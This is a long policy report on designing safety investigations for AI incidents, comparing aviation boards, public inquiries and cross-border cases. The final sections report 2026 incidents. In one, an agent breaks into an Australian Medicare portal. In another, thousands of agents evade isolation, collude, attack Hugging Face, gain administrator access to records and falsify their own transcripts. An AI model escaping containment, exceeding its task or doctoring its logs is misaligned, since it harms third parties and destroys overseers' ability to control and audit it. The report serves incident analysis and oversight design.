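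Senator Josh Hawley has suggested amending the hacking law to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks. That would cover hacks the developers didn't intend, but it would also give engineers a stronger reason to keep quiet, so Congress would need to decide at the same time how far to protect what they tell investigators.

### Two processes using the same evidence

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, enters a hospital's network and disables its appointment system. A safety board wants to know how the agent got out. Prosecutors suspect that managers ignored earlier escapes, and patients who missed treatment want compensation. The table shows one way they could all work from the same facts. It draws on the Shoreham ruling's distinction between existing records and statements to investigators, and the NTSB's distinction between facts and conclusions.

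| Material | Safety board | Prosecutors and regulators | Damages suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logs, model weights, staff messages and other existing records | Full access | Access under their own legal powers | Access through the court, with limits for privacy and trade secrets |
| Interviews with the board | Full access | Only if a judge orders it, and not as evidence against the speaker | Only if a judge orders it |
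| Near-miss reports from employees | Access to the full account | No penalty for an honest mistake that the employee reported promptly | No access |
| The board's factual report | Publishes it | May use it | May use it |
| The board's analysis and finding of cause | Publishes it | May read it, but must prove their own case | May not use it as evidence |

The company could not protect an old chat message by handing it to the board, because prosecutors could still demand the original. Employees would lose their protection if they lied to the board, destroyed evidence or caused the harm deliberately. A judge would apply the Annex 13 test to any request to disclose an interview, so neither the company nor the prosecutor would decide what stays secret.

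Prosecutors would have to build their case without the protected interviews, and the case can fail if trial witnesses have learned what was said in them. In 1987 Congress gave Oliver North, a former White House aide, immunity for his testimony about secret arms sales to Iran, and millions of people watched it on television. A jury later convicted him, but in 1990 an appeals court set the convictions aside because the testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. An AI board should therefore interview employees in private and keep its staff apart from the prosecutors. Prosecutors could also seal and date the evidence they already have before the board's interviews begin, so that they can later show it didn't come from those interviews.

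As in aviation, the board would control any test that might alter the evidence, but copies of most computer files could go to everyone on the same day. Patients might still wait years for the board's conclusions. The law could therefore require the board to publish its factual report within a year, and could extend the deadline for filing lawsuits until that report appears.

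## What happens to recommendations

A safety board can publish its findings without anyone's permission, but it can usually only recommend what other people should do about them.

There are good reasons for investigators to recommend changes rather than order them. Investigators study one accident closely, while a regulator has to consider what a rule would cost everyone it covers, including companies that have never had an accident. American regulators must also normally publish a draft rule and respond to public comments. If recommendations were orders, companies could challenge them in court, and their lawyers would treat the investigation as the first stage of that case. Investigators who can only recommend are also free to propose changes that are expensive or that the regulator has already rejected.

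### Making a recommendation hard to ignore

Investigation boards address their recommendations to named recipients, because no one in particular is responsible for acting on a recommendation to "the industry". In March 2023 a gas leak caused an explosion at a chocolate factory in West Reading, Pennsylvania, killing seven workers. The NTSB addressed 18 recommendations to the gas company, the factory's owner, federal regulators, all 50 states and several trade bodies.

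The recipient of a recommendation also needs a deadline for replying. The US Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to tell the NTSB whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and must explain a refusal. American companies have no such duty. European aviation law gives any recipient, including a manufacturer, 90 days to reply, and the investigators then have 60 days to say whether they find the reply adequate. An AI board would need something like the European rule, because it would probably address many of its recommendations to private developers.

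The NTSB's staff assess each reply, and the board's members approve a classification. "Open, unacceptable response" means the board disagrees with the reply and is still pressing for action, while "Closed, unacceptable action" means it has stopped pressing. Anyone can look up a recommendation's status in a public database. Each year the board must also send Congress a summary of the recommendations it made to the transportation department and the Coast Guard and closed as unacceptable, with the recipients' responses and the board's reasoning.

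### What an acceptance rate leaves out

The NTSB has long said that recipients accept more than 80% of its recommendations. This acceptance rate is the share of closed recommendations that the board closed as acceptable. In 2025 the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a rate of 90%. The table uses the board's counts for some of the federal agencies that receive its recommendations.

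| Recipient | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Acceptance rate | Still open, unacceptable response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60% | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |
| All transportation department agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 84% | 197 |

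The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the road-safety regulator, has a perfect rate for the year, but the board considers its response to 62 other recommendations unacceptable. The rate excludes those 62 because they are still open. They built up over a longer period, so they shouldn't simply be added to one year's closures, but a rate that omits them is a poor measure of how the regulator treats the board's more difficult requests.

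The rate also counts every recommendation equally. In March 2025 the federal pipeline regulator published a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems, as the board had asked. An Ohio county updated its emergency plan after the East Palestine train derailment, although the county has no legal authority to make local response agencies follow the plan. Both changes may be useful, but neither required anyone to refit a fleet. Suppose a board asks for nine bulletins and one new device in every airliner, but gets only the bulletins. Its acceptance rate is 90% if it closes the tenth recommendation as refused and 100% if it leaves that recommendation open, even though the device may have been the only one of the ten that would have saved many lives.

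In recent years, the Chemical Safety Board has reported closing well over 80% of the roughly 1,000 recommendations it has issued. Closure is a looser measure than implementation, because the board also closes recommendations that the recipient has refused or that no longer apply, for example because the plant has shut.

Boards could publish separate rates for recommendations that need a new regulation or major spending, and show how long each recommendation has been open. They would still be counting what recipients did, not the accidents this prevented. A board could also raise its rates by recommending only what it expected recipients to do.

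### British inquiries and their 2,625 recommendations

A British public inquiry usually closes once it has reported, so it cannot keep pressing for action as the NTSB does. The Inquiries Act sets no deadline for the government's reply. By contrast, the government had two months to respond when a House of Lords committee criticised the follow-up to inquiries in 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024).

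In 2017 the Institute for Government, a London think tank, counted 68 public inquiries since 1990, which had cost £639 million (Kirkaldy, 2017, *Aftermath of public inquiries "being neglected", warns Institute for Government*). The inquiries had made 2,625 recommendations, a figure repeated in Warwick (2024), *A review of the House of Lords Select Committee Report*. The Institute's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* reports that only six of the 68 had received dedicated follow-up from a select committee, a group of legislators that examines the work of government. That is 9%, or somewhat more excluding inquiries that were still running. This share measures only parliamentary attention, and nobody was formally tracking how many of the 2,625 recommendations the government carried out.

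The Thirlwall Inquiry, which is examining events at an English hospital, reviewed 29 earlier inquiries and found that 302 of the more than 1,400 recommendations they made, about a fifth, had been adopted (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025, *Public inquiries*). The NTSB's rate is 90%, but it includes only recommendations the board has closed, while the British count includes all of them. The 29 inquiries made an average of about 48 recommendations each, which gives a government many easy ones to choose from.

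McKee and colleagues put the average cost of these inquiries at £8.2 million between 2005 and 2014, and at £69.4 million over the following ten years. They counted 27 inquiries under way in December 2025, the most on record.

Some chairs have found their own ways to follow up. The Institute for Government told a parliamentary committee that Lord Bichard informally reconvened his inquiry into the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham to check on progress six months after he reported. Sir Brian Langstaff kept the Infected Blood Inquiry open after its final report to monitor the government's response. He could do this because his terms of reference covered that response, which most chairs' terms do not.

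The Lords committee wanted a permanent joint committee of both Houses to monitor accepted recommendations and run an online tracker, according to The Political Quarterly. The government set up a web page after the Grenfell Tower inquiry asked for a public record. In December 2025, the page had progress dashboards for only four inquiries and linked to reports for the others.

Better tracking might have saved lives, though this is hard to prove. A Lords report suggested that the Grenfell fire, which killed 72 people in 2017, might not have happened if the authorities had acted on a 2013 inquest into an earlier tower-block fire. The Nuffield Foundation's *Public inquiries* (2026) points out that nobody has systematically evaluated what inquiries achieve.

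### The collision over Washington

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet from Wichita was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died.

The later dispute concerns ADS-B, a technology with two parts. *ADS-B Out* broadcasts an aircraft's position, and the FAA has required it in most controlled airspace since 2020. *ADS-B In* receives those broadcasts and shows pilots the aircraft around them. Since 2008, the NTSB has recommended that the FAA require ADS-B In, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*, but the FAA has not done so. The jet did not have ADS-B In. The helicopter's ADS-B Out was off because of security concerns, although ground stations can relay the radar position of an aircraft that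 is not broadcasting.

Investigators simulated the flight with a receiver on board and found that the jet's crew would have received a spoken and visual warning 59 seconds before the collision and a second spoken warning at 35 seconds (NTSB, 2026). The pilots' union says the crew actually had 19 seconds to identify the helicopter.

After a year's work, the board published more than 19,000 pages of evidence, 74 findings and 50 recommendations. It attributed the collision to more than the missing receiver, citing problems with airspace design, safety oversight by the FAA and the Army, air traffic control procedures and collision-avoidance technology (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

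In March 2025 the board issued urgent recommendations about the airspace around the airport, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The FAA has since taken steps to keep helicopters and airliners apart there and has stopped controllers from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid each other. But equipping thousands of aircraft with receivers requires a new rule. The FAA had not written one, so members of Congress tried to make it do so.

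They produced two bills, the ROTOR Act in the Senate and the ALERT Act in the House. The table compares their main provisions as described in AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act* (2026) and *House Committee Advances ALERT Act*.

| | ROTOR Act | ALERT Act, as revised in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receivers | Aircraft that must have ADS-B Out must also have ADS-B In | Certain aircraft must have collision-warning equipment, with portable receivers as one alternative |
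| Deadline | End of 2031 | End of 2031 at the latest |
| Military aircraft | Fewer exemptions from broadcasting | Helicopter training flights near Washington must broadcast, unless someone grants a waiver or the mission is sensitive |
| Votes | Senate: unanimous, December 2025. House: 264 to 133, February 2026, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed | House: 396 to 10, April 2026 |

The NTSB took an unusually public part in the dispute. In December 2025 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, objected to a clause in the annual defence bill that would have let officers exempt military flights around Washington from broadcasting. Plane & Pilot's *ROTOR Act Set for Passage in Senate* quotes her letter, in which she called the clause "an unacceptable risk to the flying public". The Senate then passed the ROTOR Act, which would have removed the clause. By then the government had admitted liability for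 the crash.

The Pentagon withdrew its support for the ROTOR Act a day before the House vote, citing cost and security, according to Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?*. A clear majority voted for the bill, but it failed because the House was using a fast-track procedure that requires more than a simple majority.

The first version of the ALERT Act would have required the FAA to negotiate with industry and others over a rule on receivers. When a newspaper reported that the NTSB supported the bill, Homendy called the claim "flat-out wrong". On February 26 she and the other board members wrote to the House committees that they could not support it, and the board published a side-by-side comparison of its recommendations and the bill. The committees' leaders then met with the board and changed the text. A month after the letter, *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026)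 said that the revised bill required actions that "when completed, would address our recommendations".

This was a considerable success for a body that cannot issue orders. House leaders rewrote their bill, evidently to win the board's approval. The pilots' union still withheld its support because the bill did not require a full built-in system on airliners, and the ROTOR Act's main sponsors, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, opposed the House bill.

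Congress left for its August recess without a compromise. In October the Army released its own investigation, which found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). On November 17, 2026, nearly 22 months after the collision, the leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees announced an agreement in principle on the civilian provisions, including a requirement for ADS-B In. They had not agreed on the military provisions, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026).

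At the time of the announcement, the lawmakers did not yet have a text for the bill, according to AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*, and Cruz hoped to finish it by the end of the year. If the final law keeps the 2031 deadline, some aircraft may fly without the equipment until 23 years after the board first recommended requiring it.

### Whether investigators should be able to give orders

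This history is an argument for binding powers. The board identified a hazard and a remedy, but the FAA could decline to act, and did so for 17 years before 67 people died. Jason Ambrosi, president of the pilots' union, said that Congress had to require the equipment because the FAA had not, according to The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026). If the NTSB could have ordered the equipment itself, there would have been no need to wait for Congress.

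An order in 2008 might still have been premature, because most aircraft did not yet broadcast their positions, so a receiver would have shown pilots only some of the traffic. The complaint is much stronger for the years after 2020, when nearly every aircraft in busy airspace had to broadcast but the FAA still did not require aircraft to carry receivers.

The main objection to letting investigators write rules is that they will later have to investigate their own rules. If the NTSB had ordered a particular cockpit display and two aircraft collided while their pilots were looking down at it, the board would have to decide whether its own order had contributed. Congress separated the board from the transportation department because of the same conflict of interest. Until 1958, the Civil Aeronautics Board both wrote US aviation safety rules and investigated crashes. An investigator blamed for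 costly rules might also become as cautious as a regulator.

A legislature could instead force the regulator to decide. For example, if the NTSB had considered the FAA's response unacceptable for two years, the law could require the FAA either to propose a rule or to publish a refusal, with reasons, that a court could review. The FAA would still make the final decision, but it could no longer delay indefinitely.

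An AI board may have no regulator like the FAA to receive its recommendations. The law could then require frontier developers to respond publicly within 90 days and let the board publish its assessment of each response. That would not be enough if investigators found that a model still in use was likely to cause another serious accident within days. Another authority, such as a minister or a court, would need the power to suspend the model on the board's advice. If the board held that power itself, it might later have to investigate its own decision.

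## Investigating a failure that crosses borders

A safety board's legal powers usually stop at its country's border. When the wreckage lies in one country and the manufacturer keeps its records in another, somebody has to decide who leads the investigation and what everyone else may see. A treaty settled these questions for aviation decades ago, but most other fields have no equivalent.

### How Annex 13 divides an air accident

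Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the source of the no-blame clause, gives each country a role according to its connection with the accident.

| Connection to the accident | Role |
| --- | --- |
| The accident happened there | Opens the investigation and leads it |
| It registered the aircraft, is home to the airline, or designed or built the aircraft | May appoint an accredited representative, who can examine the wreckage, see all the relevant evidence, suggest questions for witnesses and propose findings |
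| It supplies information, facilities or experts at the leader's request | May also appoint an accredited representative |
| Its citizens died or suffered serious injuries | May send an expert, who can visit the site, follow progress and see the facts the leader has approved for release |

If an aircraft comes down in international waters, the country that registered it leads the investigation. The leading country can delegate all or part of the work to another country by agreement. It sends its draft report to the countries taking part, which normally have 60 days to comment. If it rejects a country's comments, that country can have them attached to the final report.

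Annex 13 gives the lead to the country that controls the site, even if that country caused the accident. In January 2020 Iran's air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people, and Iran led the investigation. It did not send the flight recorders to France for reading until July. Its 2021 report blamed a missile operator's mistake. Canada, which had lost dozens of citizens, rejected the report as incomplete. If the leading country does nothing, the annex recommends that the country of registration ask it to delegate the investigation, and investigate alone if it gets no answer within 30 days. This provision would not have helped Canada, because Iran did investigate.

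### Flight MH17

On July 17, 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Ukraine had the right to lead the investigation. But Russian-backed separatists held the crash site, and Ukraine's conduct was open to question because it had let airliners keep flying over a war. Malaysia could take part as the home of the airline, the United States as the builder of the aircraft, and Britain as the builder of the engines. The Netherlands had lost nearly 200 citizens, which entitled it only to send an expert. Six days after the crash, Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Dutch Safety Board.

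The delegation gave the board legal authority, but the separatists still controlled the wreckage. They handed the flight recorders to Malaysian officials, and the Dutch could not start recovering the aircraft until November. In October 2015 the board reported that the warhead of a Buk anti-aircraft missile had exploded to the left of the cockpit. It also concluded that Ukraine had had sufficient reason to close the airspace. The board did not try to establish who had fired the missile. Russia, which had taken part in the investigation, disputed the board's findings about the weapon.

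Prosecutors and police from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine investigated that question in a separate Joint Investigation Team. They traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men, in their absence, of murder and acquitted a fourth. The judges had inspected the safety board's reconstruction of the aircraft.

The MH17 investigation is a good argument for letting countries delegate inquiries to one another. The Netherlands led it despite having little formal standing, because it had an experienced investigation board and a strong reason to want the truth. But this required Ukraine's agreement, and a government with more to hide could have refused.

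### Two outbreaks that nobody could fully investigate

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax, a bacterial disease usually caught from infected livestock. At least 66 died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a military laboratory. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention has no inspectors. It lets a country complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

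The KGB took the hospital records. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, heard the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat in the 1980s and found it plausible. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and Meselson then led a team to Sverdlovsk. The team interviewed relatives and mapped where the victims had been on April 2, 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military compound, and livestock had died farther along the same line. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden confirmed that the victims had inhaled anthrax bacteria. Meselson's team published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the release. No independent investigator has established how the bacteria got out of the compound.

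The World Health Organization (WHO) had more authority over COVID-19, on paper. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report outbreaks that may become international emergencies, and the WHO can ask them to verify reports from other sources. But it cannot enter a country without that country's consent. Its team reached Wuhan in January 2021, a year after the outbreak became known, on terms agreed with China. Its joint report with Chinese scientists called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general said the team had not examined that possibility thoroughly enough, and China refused a second phase that would have included laboratory audits.

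In June 2025 the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin for COVID-19, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not investigate or exclude a laboratory accident. China had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, fuller details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. The group therefore kept every hypothesis open. China's refusal isn't evidence for a leak, since a secretive government might withhold the same records whatever had happened.

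Governments have changed the rules since then, but the WHO still needs the host country's consent to enter a laboratory or investigate an outbreak's origin. The amended health regulations, in force for most countries since September 2025, created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The pandemic agreement of May 2025 concerns prevention and the sharing of samples, vaccines and treatments.

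### Two arrangements made after a shock

After the Chernobyl explosion, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months later, countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Negotiators wrote it in about four weeks, helped by guidelines the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985. The convention requires a country to tell its neighbours at once, directly or through the agency, if an accident may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. The country must give the time, the place, the likely cause and what it knows about the release.

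The convention gives nobody a right to check the answer. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists calculated that it had probably come from the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at Mayak. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and other countries had no right to inspect the plant. Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to report an accident, because the levels in Europe were harmless.

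Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon in Syria, but not who had used it. A joint body with the United Nations identified perpetrators until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. No member has a veto within the organisation itself, and in June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let it name those responsible.

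The organisation's new Investigation and Identification Team had no access to the attack sites, so it used interviews, satellite images, munition fragments and laboratory samples. In 2020 it attributed three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force. In 2023 it attributed the 2018 attack on Douma, which killed 43 people, to the same force. Unlike a safety board, the team assigns responsibility, though it cannot try or punish anyone. Its creation shows that states can set up an investigator even when the government under investigation objects. The team could reach its findings because chemical weapons leave evidence that people can carry out of the country.

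### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an unreleased model a research task about public spending on medicine. The agent failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the data included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

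The table draws mainly on documents that the government gave to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises. The dates are Australian.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 19 (June 18 in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
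| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
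| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the breach to send the email. Australian officials then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office, partly because they had rated the impact as low.

A joint parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on October 6. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon apologised and said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach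 reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged they could choose whether to notify a government.

Australia could compel very little evidence. Its parliament can summon a witness who is in the country, but has no practical way to enforce a summons against an executive in California. The government did control the portal, so the Signals Directorate could help with a forensic investigation, and Services Australia could check its own logs against OpenAI's account. Those logs could show what the agent had sent to the server, but evidence of why it had tried to get past a refusal would be in OpenAI's transcript and training records. OpenAI offered a briefing and "supporting evidence", but the company could choose what to include.

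A criminal case might have given Australia another route, since police can ask a foreign government for evidence. But the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to the aggregator HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A prosecution would also have faced the problem of intent that American and British law share. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), called AI agents "a poor fit" for the offence of unauthorised access.

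The government ordered a rapid review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* cover reporting duties, penalties and the government's own response. They also list Services Australia and the Signals Directorate as collaborators, so two of the agencies that had handled the breach helped review the government's response to it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the findings remain unpublished and that Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

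On November 10 the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. Albanese promised mandatory reporting and an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027. The recommendations are worded more cautiously than his promises. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, and another that it explore protections for developers who report incidents and near misses. A third is that officials consider making it a crime for a developer not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

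A reporting law might have brought the notice forward to August, but not to June, when OpenAI had not yet found the breach. Detection has since improved. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, which had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Bot Mutiny lists six obligations as under consideration. One would require companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, but none would expressly give Australia a right to transcripts or training records after an incident.

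### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On September 25, 2026, at the end of a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The channel resembles the nuclear convention more than Annex 13, since it is meant to let one government warn the other. Neither government has announced any right to investigate.

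The announcement did not define an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. In the same article, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent accessing websites in either country without authorisation. He pointed out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Without domestic reporting, an official in Washington could learn about an American agent's intrusion from Chinese officials.

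Progress since September has been modest. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, days after Washington had tightened its controls on advanced chips. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

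Even a simple channel between governments could help in the first hours. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack, and Washington could call quickly to offer another explanation. But Beijing would have little reason to believe it unless somebody could later show Chinese experts the agent's transcript.

### Which country would lead an AI investigation

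Suppose a Californian company trains a model and runs it in a Norwegian data centre. A user in Brazil gives the model a task, and it disables hospital computers in Kenya and Portugal. Annex 13's main rule doesn't clearly determine which country should investigate, because the "accident" happened partly in all five.

| Who leads | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A country with victims | It has the strongest interest in the answer and holds the hospitals' logs | It cannot demand the developer's records, and several countries may claim the lead |
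| The developer's country | Its law can reach the transcripts, model weights and engineers | It may protect a valuable company or its own regulator |
| The data centre's country | It can seize the computers | The company can move the work elsewhere within hours, and local staff may know little about the model |
| The user's country | It can question the person who set the task | The instructions may have been harmless, and in the Medicare case the user was OpenAI itself |
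| An international team | No single government controls it | It needs a treaty, staff and access to evidence in each country |

The developer's country has the best access, but Chernobyl and the Iranian case show the danger of relying on it alone. A better default would be for the countries with victims to lead the investigation. They would choose one country among them to run it or, as Ukraine did, delegate it to a capable board elsewhere. The developer's country would appoint an accredited representative and would have to secure the transcripts and weights on the first day, before anyone had decided who would lead.

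Under this rule, Australia would have led the Medicare investigation and an American representative would have obtained OpenAI's records for it, but only if American law had given the representative the power to do so. Annex 13 works for a Boeing crash abroad because the NTSB already exists and can demand Boeing's records. The national duties have to come first here too, as Triolo says of the incident channel.

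Reciprocity is the harder problem. Almost every country has airlines that fly abroad, so each gains from a rule that countries must share evidence about crashes. Only a few countries have frontier AI developers, and those countries would mostly give evidence and seldom receive it. The other countries' main leverage is access to their markets. Australia could make cooperation with investigators a condition of selling AI services there, and the European Union already requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative inside the EU. A small country acting alone would risk losing the service, so the condition would work better if many countries adopted it together.

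A treaty would probably exclude military systems, as the Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, and could take years to negotiate. Two friendly governments could begin sooner with a short agreement that names a contact on each side, defines what counts as an incident, and commits each to preserve a developer's records at the other's request. Australia and the United States would be obvious candidates, since an American company has already said in Sydney that it would welcome a duty to report.

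## How the AI incidents of 2026 were investigated

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records. Their work is the fullest test so far of investigating a company at its own invitation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a target program in a specified way and retrieve a piece of data, the *flag*, as proof. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of them have never been solved by any model.

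Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face and broke into its production systems between July 11 and July 13.

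Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI, a customer, contacted the company the next day to ask whether its data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

### Six days on the premises

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice, and they spent six days in total at its San Francisco offices between July 29 and August 16. They could study the agents' logs only there, according to The Indian Express. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

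The agreement listed seven questions, among them which models took part, what the agents did and why, how they collaborated, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the benchmark itself had contributed. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records dated from July 7 or later. The investigators could not examine:

- how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern
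- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the agents had got into the systems they attacked
- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs
- what the agents did to OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13.

The investigators were free to describe the scope and general terms of the agreement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. Where a removal mattered, the two sides tried to agree on how to describe it. The investigators state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI allowed them 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private version had more than 100. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model.

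### What the extra visits changed

On the first visit OpenAI handed over about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more when the team asked for a broader set. OpenAI's staff had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the team took a random sample of the agents' messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Of 15 messages about Hugging Face, it could find the author's transcript for only three. OpenAI ran a larger version of the test and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

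For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a much simpler search. This time the team could link 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the collection. Any investigator of AI agents could use this check, because it compares two sets of records made by different systems.

The larger collection changed the findings. The team learned only on its last visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team's view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the published account would probably have been wrong about how well the agents had organised themselves.

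Even in the final collection, most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, often because its computing environment had restarted and erased the record. Before OpenAI copied the agents' messages on July 20, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held them. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or altered much, but could not rule it out.

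### AI models as readers

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, three people reading for eight hours every working day would need more than ten years to finish them. The team therefore used AI agents to search and summarise the transcripts, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

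The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. (An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, ran nearly all the rest.) Wijk and colleagues say this weakened their work. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

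The AI analysts also tended to take the side of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. One analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analyst suggested the first had exaggerated the problem. Wijk called the models "very credulous". The team saw no sign that the models lied, but did not expect to catch every lie.

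Some of the AI work was easy to check. The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so the team estimated them from clues such as an agent looking up the date. To test this method, the team hid known times and tried to predict them, with a typical error of 12 seconds. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions for comparison. There was no similar test of how the agents' motives were classified, and the investigators say they did not have time to inspect that classification carefully, so the timeline is more trustworthy than the explanations.

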